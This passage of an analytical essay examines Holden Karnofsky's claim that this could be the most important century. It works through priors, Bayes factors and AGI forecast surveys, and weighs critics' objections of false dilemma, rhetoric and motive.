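The result still depends on *h* and *f*. If *h* is a half and *f* is 10%, the odds are ten to one in favour of the hinge. If *h* is 1 in 100 and *f* is unchanged, they are about ten to one against it. Christiano assumed that the hinge is "only somewhat more to swallow" than a wild time, so he had a fairly large *h* in mind. Shlegeris thought that living in the most influential century is only about ten times as surprising as being so early. Ardenlk asked whether Christiano's argument was much the same, and it does depend on a ratio of that sort.

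The hypothesis that we don't live at a wild time doesn't share the factor *w*, so the listener's suspicion is strongest when wild views are compared with it. Suppose *w* is 1 in 100,000, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an argument this convincing for a wild time would appear if we didn't live at one. The odds are then still 100 to 1 that we don't. Christiano therefore thought that people looking for errors should examine the argument for a wild time instead of forecasts about AI. To reject that argument, they would have to doubt that the stars are real and within reach, or expect humanity to die out before reaching them.

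### Garfinkel's reconstruction

The next day, Garfinkel suggested a version of the argument that he found easier to follow. It has two steps. We have strong reasons to think it at least plausible that the hinge is near on a historical scale, so a reasonable person should give at least a 20% chance to its happening in the next 10,000 years. If it does happen in that time, the chance that it happens in this century should be something like 1 in 100. The new prior for this century is therefore at least

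0.20 × 0.01 = 0.002, or 0.2%.

Karnofsky replied that this sounded right to him and that he also agreed with Christiano. In the same reply he conceded, as described earlier, that the conservative view is less wild than his own.

A prior of 0.2% is far higher than the listener's infinitesimal odds. Raising it to 10% takes evidence with a Bayes factor of about 55, compared with the 10 million that MacAskill required to raise a prior of 1 in 100 million. In Garfinkel's earlier test, setting *r* to 0.2% and keeping the other two figures the same gives about six mistaken believers for every correct one, instead of 12,500. Most believers would still be wrong, so much of the suspicion remains under this reconstruction. To reduce it further, Karnofsky would have to show that his reasoning about AI is more reliable or less biased than most reasoning about the hinge.

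The argument depends mostly on the 20% figure, which doesn't come from the wildness of every view. Garfinkel said that people can find the 20% fishy in the usual way, but that the ordinary evidence for it is obviously robust. He didn't list that evidence. The limit on economic growth is a good candidate, though people need not make the decisive choices at the time growth ends.

Someone who holds the slower form of the conservative view may not accept the 20% either. If they think the hinge has a 20% chance of happening in the next 100,000 years, spread evenly, the chance that it happens this century is only 0.02%. A longer wait before settlement therefore lowers the prior for this century, though it hardly changes how early we are in the galaxy's history.

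### The improbability in bits

Nobody in the exchange calculated how much of the improbability the conservative already accepts, so the following is an added illustration. It measures improbability in bits, where each bit halves the probability. An event with a 1 in 8 chance costs three bits. Suppose someone picks a moment at random from Karnofsky's timeline, which runs for 15.2 billion years from the beginning of the universe to the full settlement of the galaxy. The cost of landing in a given 100,000-year window is

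log₂(15,200,000,000 ÷ 100,000) = log₂(152,000) ≈ 17 bits.

Landing in a given century within that window costs

log₂(1,000) ≈ 10 bits more.

Karnofsky's view requires 27 bits of evidence in all, but a conservative who expects settlement in 100,000 years has already accepted 17 of them and needs evidence for only the other ten. This is the best argument that the conservative view lowers the burden of proof. Ten bits is still a factor of about 1,000, much larger than Garfinkel's tenfold difference, although Karnofsky is right that the two views look the same on his chart of the galaxy.

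The costs change if we count people instead of years. Take MacAskill's figure of 10²⁴ people for a partly settled galaxy, and assume that 13 billion people are born this century, at today's birth rate. The answer then depends on how many people are born in each of the other 999 centuries of the window:

| What we count | Cost of the 100,000-year window | Extra cost of this century | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
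| Years | 17 bits | 10 bits | 27 bits |
| People, if births stay at today's rate | 36 bits | 10 bits | 46 bits |
| People, if later births fall to a tenth of today's rate | 39 bits | 7 bits | 46 bits |
| People, if later births rise to ten times today's rate | 33 bits | 13 bits | 46 bits |

Counting people makes our earliness much more surprising, because a settled galaxy has so many inhabitants. It makes this century more surprising within the window only if the population grows before settlement. If civilizations collapse and most later centuries have few people, as in Karnofsky's slow timetable, an unusually large share of the people in the window live now, and the extra surprise falls to about seven bits.

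In a comment on Karnofsky's essay, Ward raised the question of counting people. About 7 billion of the 115 billion people who have ever lived are alive today, and because we live longer, we have had about 15% of all human experience so far. Being alive now therefore has an improbability of only about four bits, or three if we count experience. Ward concluded that it doesn't seem crazy for people alive today to be special among everyone who lives before expansion. But like Alexander's 7%, these figures are shares of history so far, so they give the right improbability only if expansion is about to begin. Ward also noted that if population grows quickly until expansion, many generations could reasonably think they were near something big.

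Karnofsky answered that he finds it wild how early we live among everyone who will ever live in the galaxy. That strangeness comes from placing us in the 100,000-year window, which both his view and the conservative view do. Someone who expects humanity to die out on Earth within a few thousand years doesn't accept that we are so early, so the calculation makes Karnofsky's view easier to accept only for people who already expect humanity to settle the galaxy.

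### Karnofsky's account of the burden of proof

Karnofsky took up the burden of proof in *Forecasting transformative AI*, published on 17 August 2021, less than three weeks after his reply to Garfinkel. He thinks people who call a claim too wild usually have in mind some simple way of looking at it that makes it seem very unlikely. For example, someone who predicts that college will be obsolete in ten years has to explain why the next decade will differ from the hundreds of years in which it wasn't. Each way of looking at a claim gives a prior, and we can ask how much evidence would overcome it.

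Karnofsky begins with the prior that had made him most hesitant. Humans have existed for between 50,000 and 5 million years, depending on who counts as human. If our future is as long as our past, humanity will span between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries, so each century has a 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 chance of being the most important. If civilization lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million.

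He then raises the prior to about 1 in 1,000 by counting the 1,000 centuries in which expansion might begin, as described earlier. He gets the same figure by assuming a 10% chance that a galaxy-wide civilization will launch in the next 100 centuries, which is Garfinkel's calculation with 10% in place of 20%. Counting 1,000 centuries makes the prior slightly too high by Karnofsky's own standards, because he thinks it more likely than not that settlement will never happen. Allowing for that reduces the prior to less than 1 in 2,000.

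A second prior is based on how long people have been trying to build AI rather than on our place in history. Karnofsky takes it from an Open Philanthropy report on what he calls semi-informative priors. The report describes what someone could predict about artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities) if all they knew was how long people had been working on it, how much had been invested and that nobody had yet succeeded.

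The report builds on methods for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. The simplest is Laplace's rule, which Ord applied to the hinge. If people began trying in 1956 and had failed in each of the 65 years up to 2021, the rule gives a 54% chance that they succeed by 2100. If they had failed for 10,000 years, it gives only 0.8%. The report uses more elaborate methods, and its best guess is 20% by 2100, with a range of 5 to 35%. Its results depend less on the starting date than one might expect, because even if people have implicitly been trying since civilization began, the coming decades will contain a large share of all the research and computing that has ever gone into the attempt.

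Starting from this prior of 20%, much less evidence is needed to reach Karnofsky's estimate of about a two in three chance that transformative AI arrives by 2100. The update takes a Bayes factor of only 8, which a few pieces of moderately good evidence could supply.

The claim that this is the most important century requires more than the arrival of transformative AI. Karnofsky adds two steps and gives each at least a 50% chance if the one before it holds. The first is that digital people, misaligned AI or something else then replaces humans as the main force in world events. The second is that this new force can create a stable galaxy-wide civilization lasting billions of years. If both chances are exactly 50%, the two-in-three chance of transformative AI falls to 33% after the first step and 17% after the second. Starting from the report's 20% instead gives 5%, fifty times the 1 in 1,000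 that Karnofsky got by counting centuries.

Most of that difference comes from the evidence that AI research is young, combined with the two 50% figures. Those figures are Karnofsky's judgments about what AI would do, and no base rate supports them. A skeptic can therefore accept that AGI is fairly likely this century and still demand strong evidence that it will determine the galaxy's future.

Economic history gives a third prior. AI of the kind Karnofsky describes might make the world economy grow by 100% a year or more, but it has grown by only a few percent a year for two centuries. Karnofsky calls this a reasonable objection and says it makes him especially skeptical of transformative AI by 2036. Besides the long-run acceleration discussed earlier, he cites another Open Philanthropy report, on the likelihood of growth above 30% a year by 2100, which found both explosive growth and stagnation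 plausible. Roodman's curve puts explosive growth between 2043 and 2065, but Roodman warned that it can't fully accommodate a change as sudden as the industrial revolution. Karnofsky uses these results to show that rapid change isn't absurd, but doesn't treat them as his main forecast.

He also discusses the complaint that enthusiasts have always said AI would arrive soon. A review of past predictions found that hopes for human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed it as a medium-term possibility, and the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. So there was one period of excessive optimism about human-level AI, rather than a long series of them. That is some reason to be cautious about later forecasts, but a weak reason to reject them all.

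Karnofsky discloses that his own organisation produced the reports behind the last three of these priors. His case would be stronger if people with no stake in the conclusion had reached similar numbers.

Near the end of the essay, Karnofsky objects to general rules for dismissing such claims, like refusing, without overwhelming evidence, to believe anyone who says their cause is hugely important or any claim that sounds wild. Presumably some people will live in the most important century, and these rules would reliably lead them to conclude that they don't. He is right that this is dangerous, though the rules would rarely give the wrong answer. If there are 1,000 centuries, someone who always answers "not this one" is right 999 times. The danger is that people in the remaining century would fail to act, which is a better reason to examine the evidence than to believe the claim.

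### What current forecasts add

Strangeness aside, the claim about this century depends on evidence about AI, and surveys are one source. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the survey's panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. To count as AGI in the survey, a system must outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. These forecasts are well above the 20% by 2100 that Karnofsky took from the age of AI research. But building settlements on other planets is physical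 work, so the forecasts don't directly address his claim about the galaxy.

Another recent survey gives a reason to expect slower change. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes a survey of 1,580 respondents by the research group AI Impacts. They gave an even chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance that every occupation will be automated only by 2098. The researchers don't know why the two dates are so far apart. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024, and forecasts made around then may already be too slow. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with the following 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, experts did better but were still too slow, and mostly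 only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 were also too slow.

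## The charges of false dilemma and rhetoric

Critics of the claim that every view of the future is wild have to examine how Karnofsky built the argument, because they can't wait to see whether the claim proves right, as many people now alive can with forecasts about AI. They can object that he left out an option or that he persuades by means other than evidence. Several of the critics who raise such objections were writing about the AI debate in general, so their objections apply to Karnofsky only where his argument has the same fault.

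### An ordinary future

A false dilemma treats a list of options as complete when some are missing. DeBoer makes this charge about the AI debate. In a passage that The Algorithmic Bridge's *(M)ending the World* quotes, he complains that commentators offer only utopia or apocalypse, as if "No third path is possible", and ignore the chance that the world will mostly go on as it has, which he says is always the best bet. In *Our Dystopian AI Future Isn't Skynet*, deBoer (2024) blames the media's desire for clicks. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) still describes much of the debate as a choice between the same two extremes.

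Some writers do pose a false dilemma. *The future will be weirder than that*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that only two futures are plausible, one in which AI progress slows down and one in which superintelligence fills the future with digital minds and self-replicating probes. It finds no plausible middle ground in which transformative AI arrives and factory farming survives. But the post overlooks a possibility, because transformative AI, as Karnofsky defined it, need only change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and that revolution gave rise to factory farming.

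Karnofsky's list has no such gap, because his skeptical view includes a future in which people get by on Earth and eventually die out. The charge is stronger against his title, because he conceded that plain extinction would not be particularly wild. 80,000 Hours goes further than he does and calls a coherent boring future "an illusion that comes from not inspecting those scenarios too closely". But it is coherent for a species to stay on its own planet and then go extinct, as most species have.

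A better reply is that ordinary times don't last. Suppose a decade counts as ordinary if no change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution begins in it. Two such changes have begun in roughly 10,000 years, or one for every 500 decades. At that rate, the chance of n ordinary decades in a row is

0.998ⁿ,

which is 98% for a century, 82% for a thousand years and about 13% for 10,000 years. DeBoer's bet is excellent for someone planning the next few years and poor for someone asking about the whole of history. Still, humanity could die out before the next great change, and not every great change leads to the stars.

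The Algorithmic Bridge makes its own argument for the ordinary future by imagining a button with a tiny chance of solving all the world's problems and an equally tiny chance of killing everyone. It points out that nearly all the possible results must lie in between. A 1% chance of each extreme does leave 98% for everything in between, but a 40% chance of each would leave only 20%. The argument therefore depends on the extremes being unlikely, which is what the two sides disagree about. The newsletter also concedes part of Karnofsky's point by granting that it is "hard to deny that we're living in special times", at least technologically.

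In *The penalty of Adams*, a review of Adam Kirsch's *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023), the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2026) argues that a middle path between antihumanism and transhumanism cannot be sustained, so those two are the only true alternatives. Antihumanists would welcome the end of humanity for nature's sake, while transhumanists want to remake human beings with technology. Kirsch defends a humanism between them. Ćirković replies that biological and cultural evolution would continue even if everyone adopted Kirsch's position tomorrow. He asks whether keeping humanity as it is would require bans on advanced AI research or space settlement, and how a liberal society would survive a fanatic with weapons of mass destruction.

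He is right that a middle position is hard to keep for a very long time, though he gives no reason to expect it to end soon. He also gets to only two options partly by defining "transhumanism" as any view on which the human condition is not fixed and people can rationally improve it. By that standard, someone who supports vaccination is a transhumanist, so the definition excludes a middle position without any argument against it.

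### Degrees of wildness

Garfinkel and Ardenlk objected in the comments that futures can be wild to very different degrees. Karnofsky is most open to this objection when he writes, "In the scheme of things, this 'conservative' view and my view are the same." If one claim has odds of 1 in 1,000 and another has odds of 1 in a million, calling both "wild" hides a thousandfold difference in probability.

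His best defence is that "wild" marks a threshold. A doctor can call fevers of 40 and 42 degrees dangerous without thinking them equally dangerous. Similarly, two views can both deserve a double take without being equally wild. This defends the title but gives no reason to treat the two views alike once we have examined them.

### Credences of 90%, 30% and 0.1%

Karnofsky criticizes people who expect settlement for placing us at an extraordinary time, and people who rule it out for being too confident. One could object that neither criticism applies to someone who gives settlement a middling probability. This objection is easiest to judge with numbers, so each case below starts from even odds, purely for illustration.

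Someone who gives settlement a 90% chance clearly believes that we live near the start of an enormous history. Moving from even odds to 90% takes evidence with a Bayes factor of 9, which is hard to find while nobody has built a machine that copies itself from raw rock. Karnofsky does not hold this view himself, because he puts the chance of settlement below 50%.

Someone who gives settlement a 0.1% chance needs a Bayes factor of 999 in the other direction, and the complaint about overconfidence applies. If settlement would produce MacAskill's 10²⁴ people, even a 0.1% chance of it means an expected 10²¹ people, about ten billion times as many as have lived so far. That matters to anyone who decides by expected value, but it is not evidence that 0.1% is too low.

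Someone who starts at even odds needs a Bayes factor of only 7/3, or about 2.3, against space settlement to reach a credence of 30% that it will happen, which is hardly overconfident. Because they think settlement probably won't happen, they don't believe that our time is special, only that it might be.

Karnofsky could answer that having to take such a possibility seriously is already remarkable. Suppose one lottery ticket in 10 million wins, and a player whose first few numbers have come up is 30% sure that she will win. She will probably lose, but she is in a very unusual position. If players who are 30% sure win 30% of the time, there are at most 10/3 of them for every winner, so at most about one player in 3 million ever becomes that confident.

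The comparison holds if most people who ever live are born after the galaxy is settled, because almost none of them would face our uncertainty. But if humanity dies out on Earth, everyone who learns some astronomy before the end might reasonably have the same 30% credence, and our position would be common. The person with a 30% credence doesn't know which will happen. The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that *every* view is wild, but not against the weaker conclusion that, on every reasonable view, there is a real chance that we live at an exceptional time.

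### The word, the chart and the order of the claims

Karnofsky's argument can also persuade for a reason unrelated to its strength. He shifts between senses of "wild", and repeating the word makes two conclusions look like one. The best reply is to defend the weaker conclusion, which can be stated without the word.

A critic could object that the scale of Karnofsky's chart decides the result. A century and 100,000 years look alike because each pixel covers about 10 million years. On this chart, his view would also look the same as one that placed the decisive moment at the first stone tools, some three million years ago. Karnofsky can answer that he drew the chart to show how early we are, which it does fairly. He can also point out that just below it he says the conservative view lacks the same urgency for our generation, though readers may remember the chart better than that sentence.

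The order of his claims could also have an effect. In *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he starts with a galaxy-wide civilization at some time in the next 100,000 years. He expects many people to find this plausible, and remarks that it "already is pretty wild". He then argues that accelerating growth could bring it much sooner. Someone who has just accepted one strange claim may accept the next too easily. Probability theory offers a check, because for any claims A and B,

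P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) = P(B) × P(A given B).

The order in which people hear two claims can't change how likely it is that both are true. If listeners would put that chance at 30% after hearing about the distant future first, but at 10% after hearing about this century first, they are being persuaded partly by the order. Nobody seems to have tested this with Karnofsky's claims. In his defence, it is hard to explain how soon something might happen before explaining what it is.

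A related trick is the motte and bailey, in which someone makes an extravagant claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. In *The Machine God's Existence Would Insist Upon Itself, Wouldn't It?* (2026), deBoer accused AI enthusiasts of doing this constantly. A critic could bring the same charge against Karnofsky, with our early place in history as the modest claim and the importance of this century as the extravagant one. The charge would be fair if he used only the first claim to defend the second. But he uses our early place in history to raise the starting probability for this century to around 1 in 1,000, and relies on separate evidence about AI for the rest.

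### Cremer's complaint

Carla Zoe Cremer's criticism in Vox, *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), comes closest to Karnofsky's own writing. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good possible, and Open Philanthropy is among its donors. Cremer wrote after the trading firms of Sam Bankman-Fried, another large donor, collapsed. She argues that the movement rewards its leading figures with admiration instead of fast cars, and that people consider these figures' "often incomprehensible fantasies about the future" too brilliant to fully grasp.

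On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called JWS took this as a criticism of Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes, and thought it unfair. JWS called the blog "a really clear presentation" of how misaligned AI could affect the long-run future, whether or not one agrees with it. Milan Griffes (2023), in *[Link] How effective altruists ignored risk*, agreed that Cremer had been uncharitable, but traced her description to Karnofsky's own words. Karnofsky had called the future he imagined "radically unfamiliar" and said that his thesis had a "wacky, sci-fi feel".

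JWS is right about the prose. A future can be almost impossible to picture even when the reasons for expecting it are easy to follow, and the opening essay uses little more than a list of options and some division. But Karnofsky's frankness may itself be persuasive, because readers may feel that a writer who admits he sounds deluded has dealt with that objection when he has only stated it.

A more serious complaint from Cremer is that futurism "decouples arguments from verification". If people are wrong about how an action today will affect the world in 300 years, neither they nor their donors will ever find out. The conservative timetable is more than 300 times as long. But some of what the argument depends on can be checked much sooner, including whether machines can copy themselves and whether other planets show signs of life. Karnofsky also put dates on his forecasts of transformative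 AI, the earliest of which is 2036.

Cremer doesn't blame concern for the distant future itself. She had urged MacAskill to adopt safeguards such as conflict-of-interest reporting, incentives for whistleblowers and democratic control of grants. With Luke Kemp, she had also argued that people elsewhere may not share Silicon Valley's idea of a good future. This last point doesn't undermine Karnofsky's argument, because he doesn't assume that settling the galaxy would be good. Her safeguards would still help his case, since Open Philanthropy both acted on his conclusion and produced many of the reports it relies on.

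Griffes also cited the economist Tyler Cowen, who doubted that people at the Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's charitable fund, could predict dangers to all humanity when hardly anyone there had foreseen the danger to the fund itself. Jan Kulveit answered that Sequoia Capital and SoftBank, with billions at stake and more expertise in company finances, had missed it too. The episode is a modest reason to distrust forecasts that rest on the judgment of people in this circle, including some of Karnofsky's estimates about AI, but it has no bearing on whether 100,000 years is a small part of the galaxy's history.

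### Stories and motives

Sigal Samuel's Vox essay *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview* considers how a whole story can persuade a reader. She had been reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill us all. Their arguments seemed compelling until she turned to people who see AI as a normal technology, whose arguments seemed compelling too. She compares the experience to looking at the drawing that can be seen as a rabbit or a duck, but never as both at once.

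Samuel concludes that these are rival worldviews. Each combines assumptions, ways of interpreting evidence, methods of prediction and values, and these parts fit together so well that a reader may not notice a faulty one. She proposes separating the parts to examine each one.

She was writing about people who are nearly certain. Yudkowsky has put the odds of doom at 99.5%, and Soares told her his figure was above 95%. Karnofsky is far less certain about the galaxy, and people can consider both the rabbit and the duck by assigning each a probability. Even so, his essay depends on a value judgment. He writes that some of what we do might matter more than anything ever will again, which follows only if what happens around distant stars matters a great deal. A reader can accept his account of our place in time and reject that judgment.

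Other critics look for motives. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, deBoer invokes his temporal Copernican principle, that we should distrust the impulse to believe we live in the most important time in history. He suspects that prominent AI enthusiasts are daydreamers who long to escape ordinary life. Under one of his essays on AI, a reader called FionnM objected that this is Bulverism, the fallacy of explaining why someone holds a belief instead of showing that it is false. Atheists and Christians, for example, can each invent a psychological need to explain the other's position, but neither explanation is evidence about whether God exists.

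FionnM goes slightly too far in calling motives irrelevant. If we believe a claim because someone we trust believes it, that person's motives affect how strong our evidence is. They hardly matter once we can check the argument ourselves. DeBoer's suspicion therefore gives us some reason to doubt Karnofsky's guesses about how AI will affect the world, but almost none to doubt the timeline of the galaxy.

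### Becker and Ćirković

The science journalist Adam Becker attacks both motives and reasoning in *More Everything Forever* (2025), a book about the futures that Silicon Valley promises. He writes of "the leaders of Silicon Valley and their kept futurists". In an openly hostile review, Ćirković quotes the line and replies that a foundation grant supported Becker too. Neither man's funding is evidence about whether people will live on other planets.

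Ćirković accuses Becker of contradicting himself. He argues that if superintelligent AI is impossible, nobody needs heavy regulation to stop companies from building it, and that if "We are not leaving Earth", a line he attributes to Becker, it makes no sense to warn that space settlement will drain resources from better causes. But these positions don't contradict each other. A company that fails to build superintelligence might build something else that is dangerous, and a government could waste a fortune on an impossible space settlement, just as it could on a perpetual-motion machine.

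Ćirković has a stronger argument about Mars. Becker says that if another asteroid like the one of 66 million years ago struck, people would be safer staying on Earth than moving to the kind of Mars base Elon Musk wants to build. Everyone on Earth would probably die, he says, but everyone on Mars definitely would without supplies from Earth. Ćirković replies that Becker treats a current plan as if it were permanent, like a Sumerian engineer who has seen only stone wheels and decides that lands without the right stone must always import them. Becker is probably right about the first Martian bases, but we can infer little from that about what people could build in 10,000 years. Ćirković is too confident when he calls eventual independence from Earth almost certain, since Turyshev could not put a date on it.

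If Becker means that people will never leave Earth, he has the kind of confidence that Karnofsky finds wild. Kirsch is similarly confident when he writes that no organic life form will ever be durable enough to survive interstellar travel. Ćirković complains that Kirsch offers no argument for this claim. Machines could make the journey even if Kirsch is right.

Towards the end of his book, Becker asks what the future holds if not an immortal life in space, and answers that he doesn't know. Ćirković treats this as an admission of intellectual bankruptcy, but it is a good answer, because people can doubt a prediction without having a complete alternative. Still, someone who doesn't know what the long-run future holds should also hesitate to rule out possible futures.

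### AI as a normal technology

People can also decline to say anything about the distant future. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) is a prominent example of what Samuel calls the normalist camp. In her description, normalists expect AI to be a big deal in the way electricity and the internet were. They think society will adapt to it, and that with safety research and the right regulations, nothing truly catastrophic will happen. In MIT Technology Review, James O'Donnell presented Narayanan and Kapoor's position as a third option for people tired of choosing between utopia and dystopia.

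DeBoer's picture of recent history supports a view of this kind. *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring* argues that someone taken from 1926 to 1976 would find the world nearly unrecognisable, while someone taken from 1976 to 2026 would soon find it quite familiar. DeBoer adds that if AI were truly transformative, nobody would have to argue for it, just as nobody has to write essays defending indoor plumbing. A reader replied that the car had not yet proved itself in 1880. The reader is right, because this test works only after a transformation has happened.

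If the normalist view covers only the coming decades, it directly opposes Karnofsky's own view, which requires AI to speed up progress enormously by 2100. But it isn't an exception to his argument about all possible views, because that argument is about the long-term future. Someone who expects AI to remain a normal technology until 2075 can also expect humanity to settle the galaxy 50,000 years later, which is the conservative view, or to die out on Earth, and the next fifty years might not show which is right.

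It is often reasonable to leave the question of humanity's long-term future open. A regulator deciding how to test medical software doesn't need a view on whether humanity will settle the galaxy. But people who reject Karnofsky's claim *because* it places us at such a special time can't leave the question open, since their objection is itself about where we stand in the whole of history. And if they hold that AI will be a normal technology forever, they are making a prediction that reaches at least as far into the future as his.

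### Where the absurdity heuristic fails

The best case for the essay is that it identifies a subject on which the absurdity heuristic, a useful rule of thumb, stops working. People often reject claims because they sound absurd, and this works because false claims usually sound absurd more often than true ones. Suppose that half of false claims about some everyday matter sound absurd, but only one in twenty true claims does. Sounding absurd is then evidence against a claim, with a Bayes factor of 10 (0.5/0.05).

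Sounding absurd may be weak evidence against a claim about the distant future. If 95% of false claims about it sound absurd and so do 90% of true ones, absurdity raises the odds that a claim is false by a factor of only about 1.06, which is almost no evidence. Karnofsky says that facing how wild our situation seems to be was key to overcoming his own skepticism. 80,000 Hours similarly defends him, arguing that it would be hardly less weird if our galactic future were an illusion inside a computer simulation, and that even if the most exciting events are generations away, we still live around the most remarkable time in the universe's history.

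This defence needs most of the plausible futures to sound strange, and quiet extinction on Earth does not. If quiet extinction has a 40% chance, the truth about the future has at most a 60% chance of sounding absurd. If false claims still have a 95% chance of sounding absurd, the factor rises to about 1.6. That makes absurdity weak evidence against the claim about this century, so a skeptic needs a better reason to dismiss it than how it sounds.
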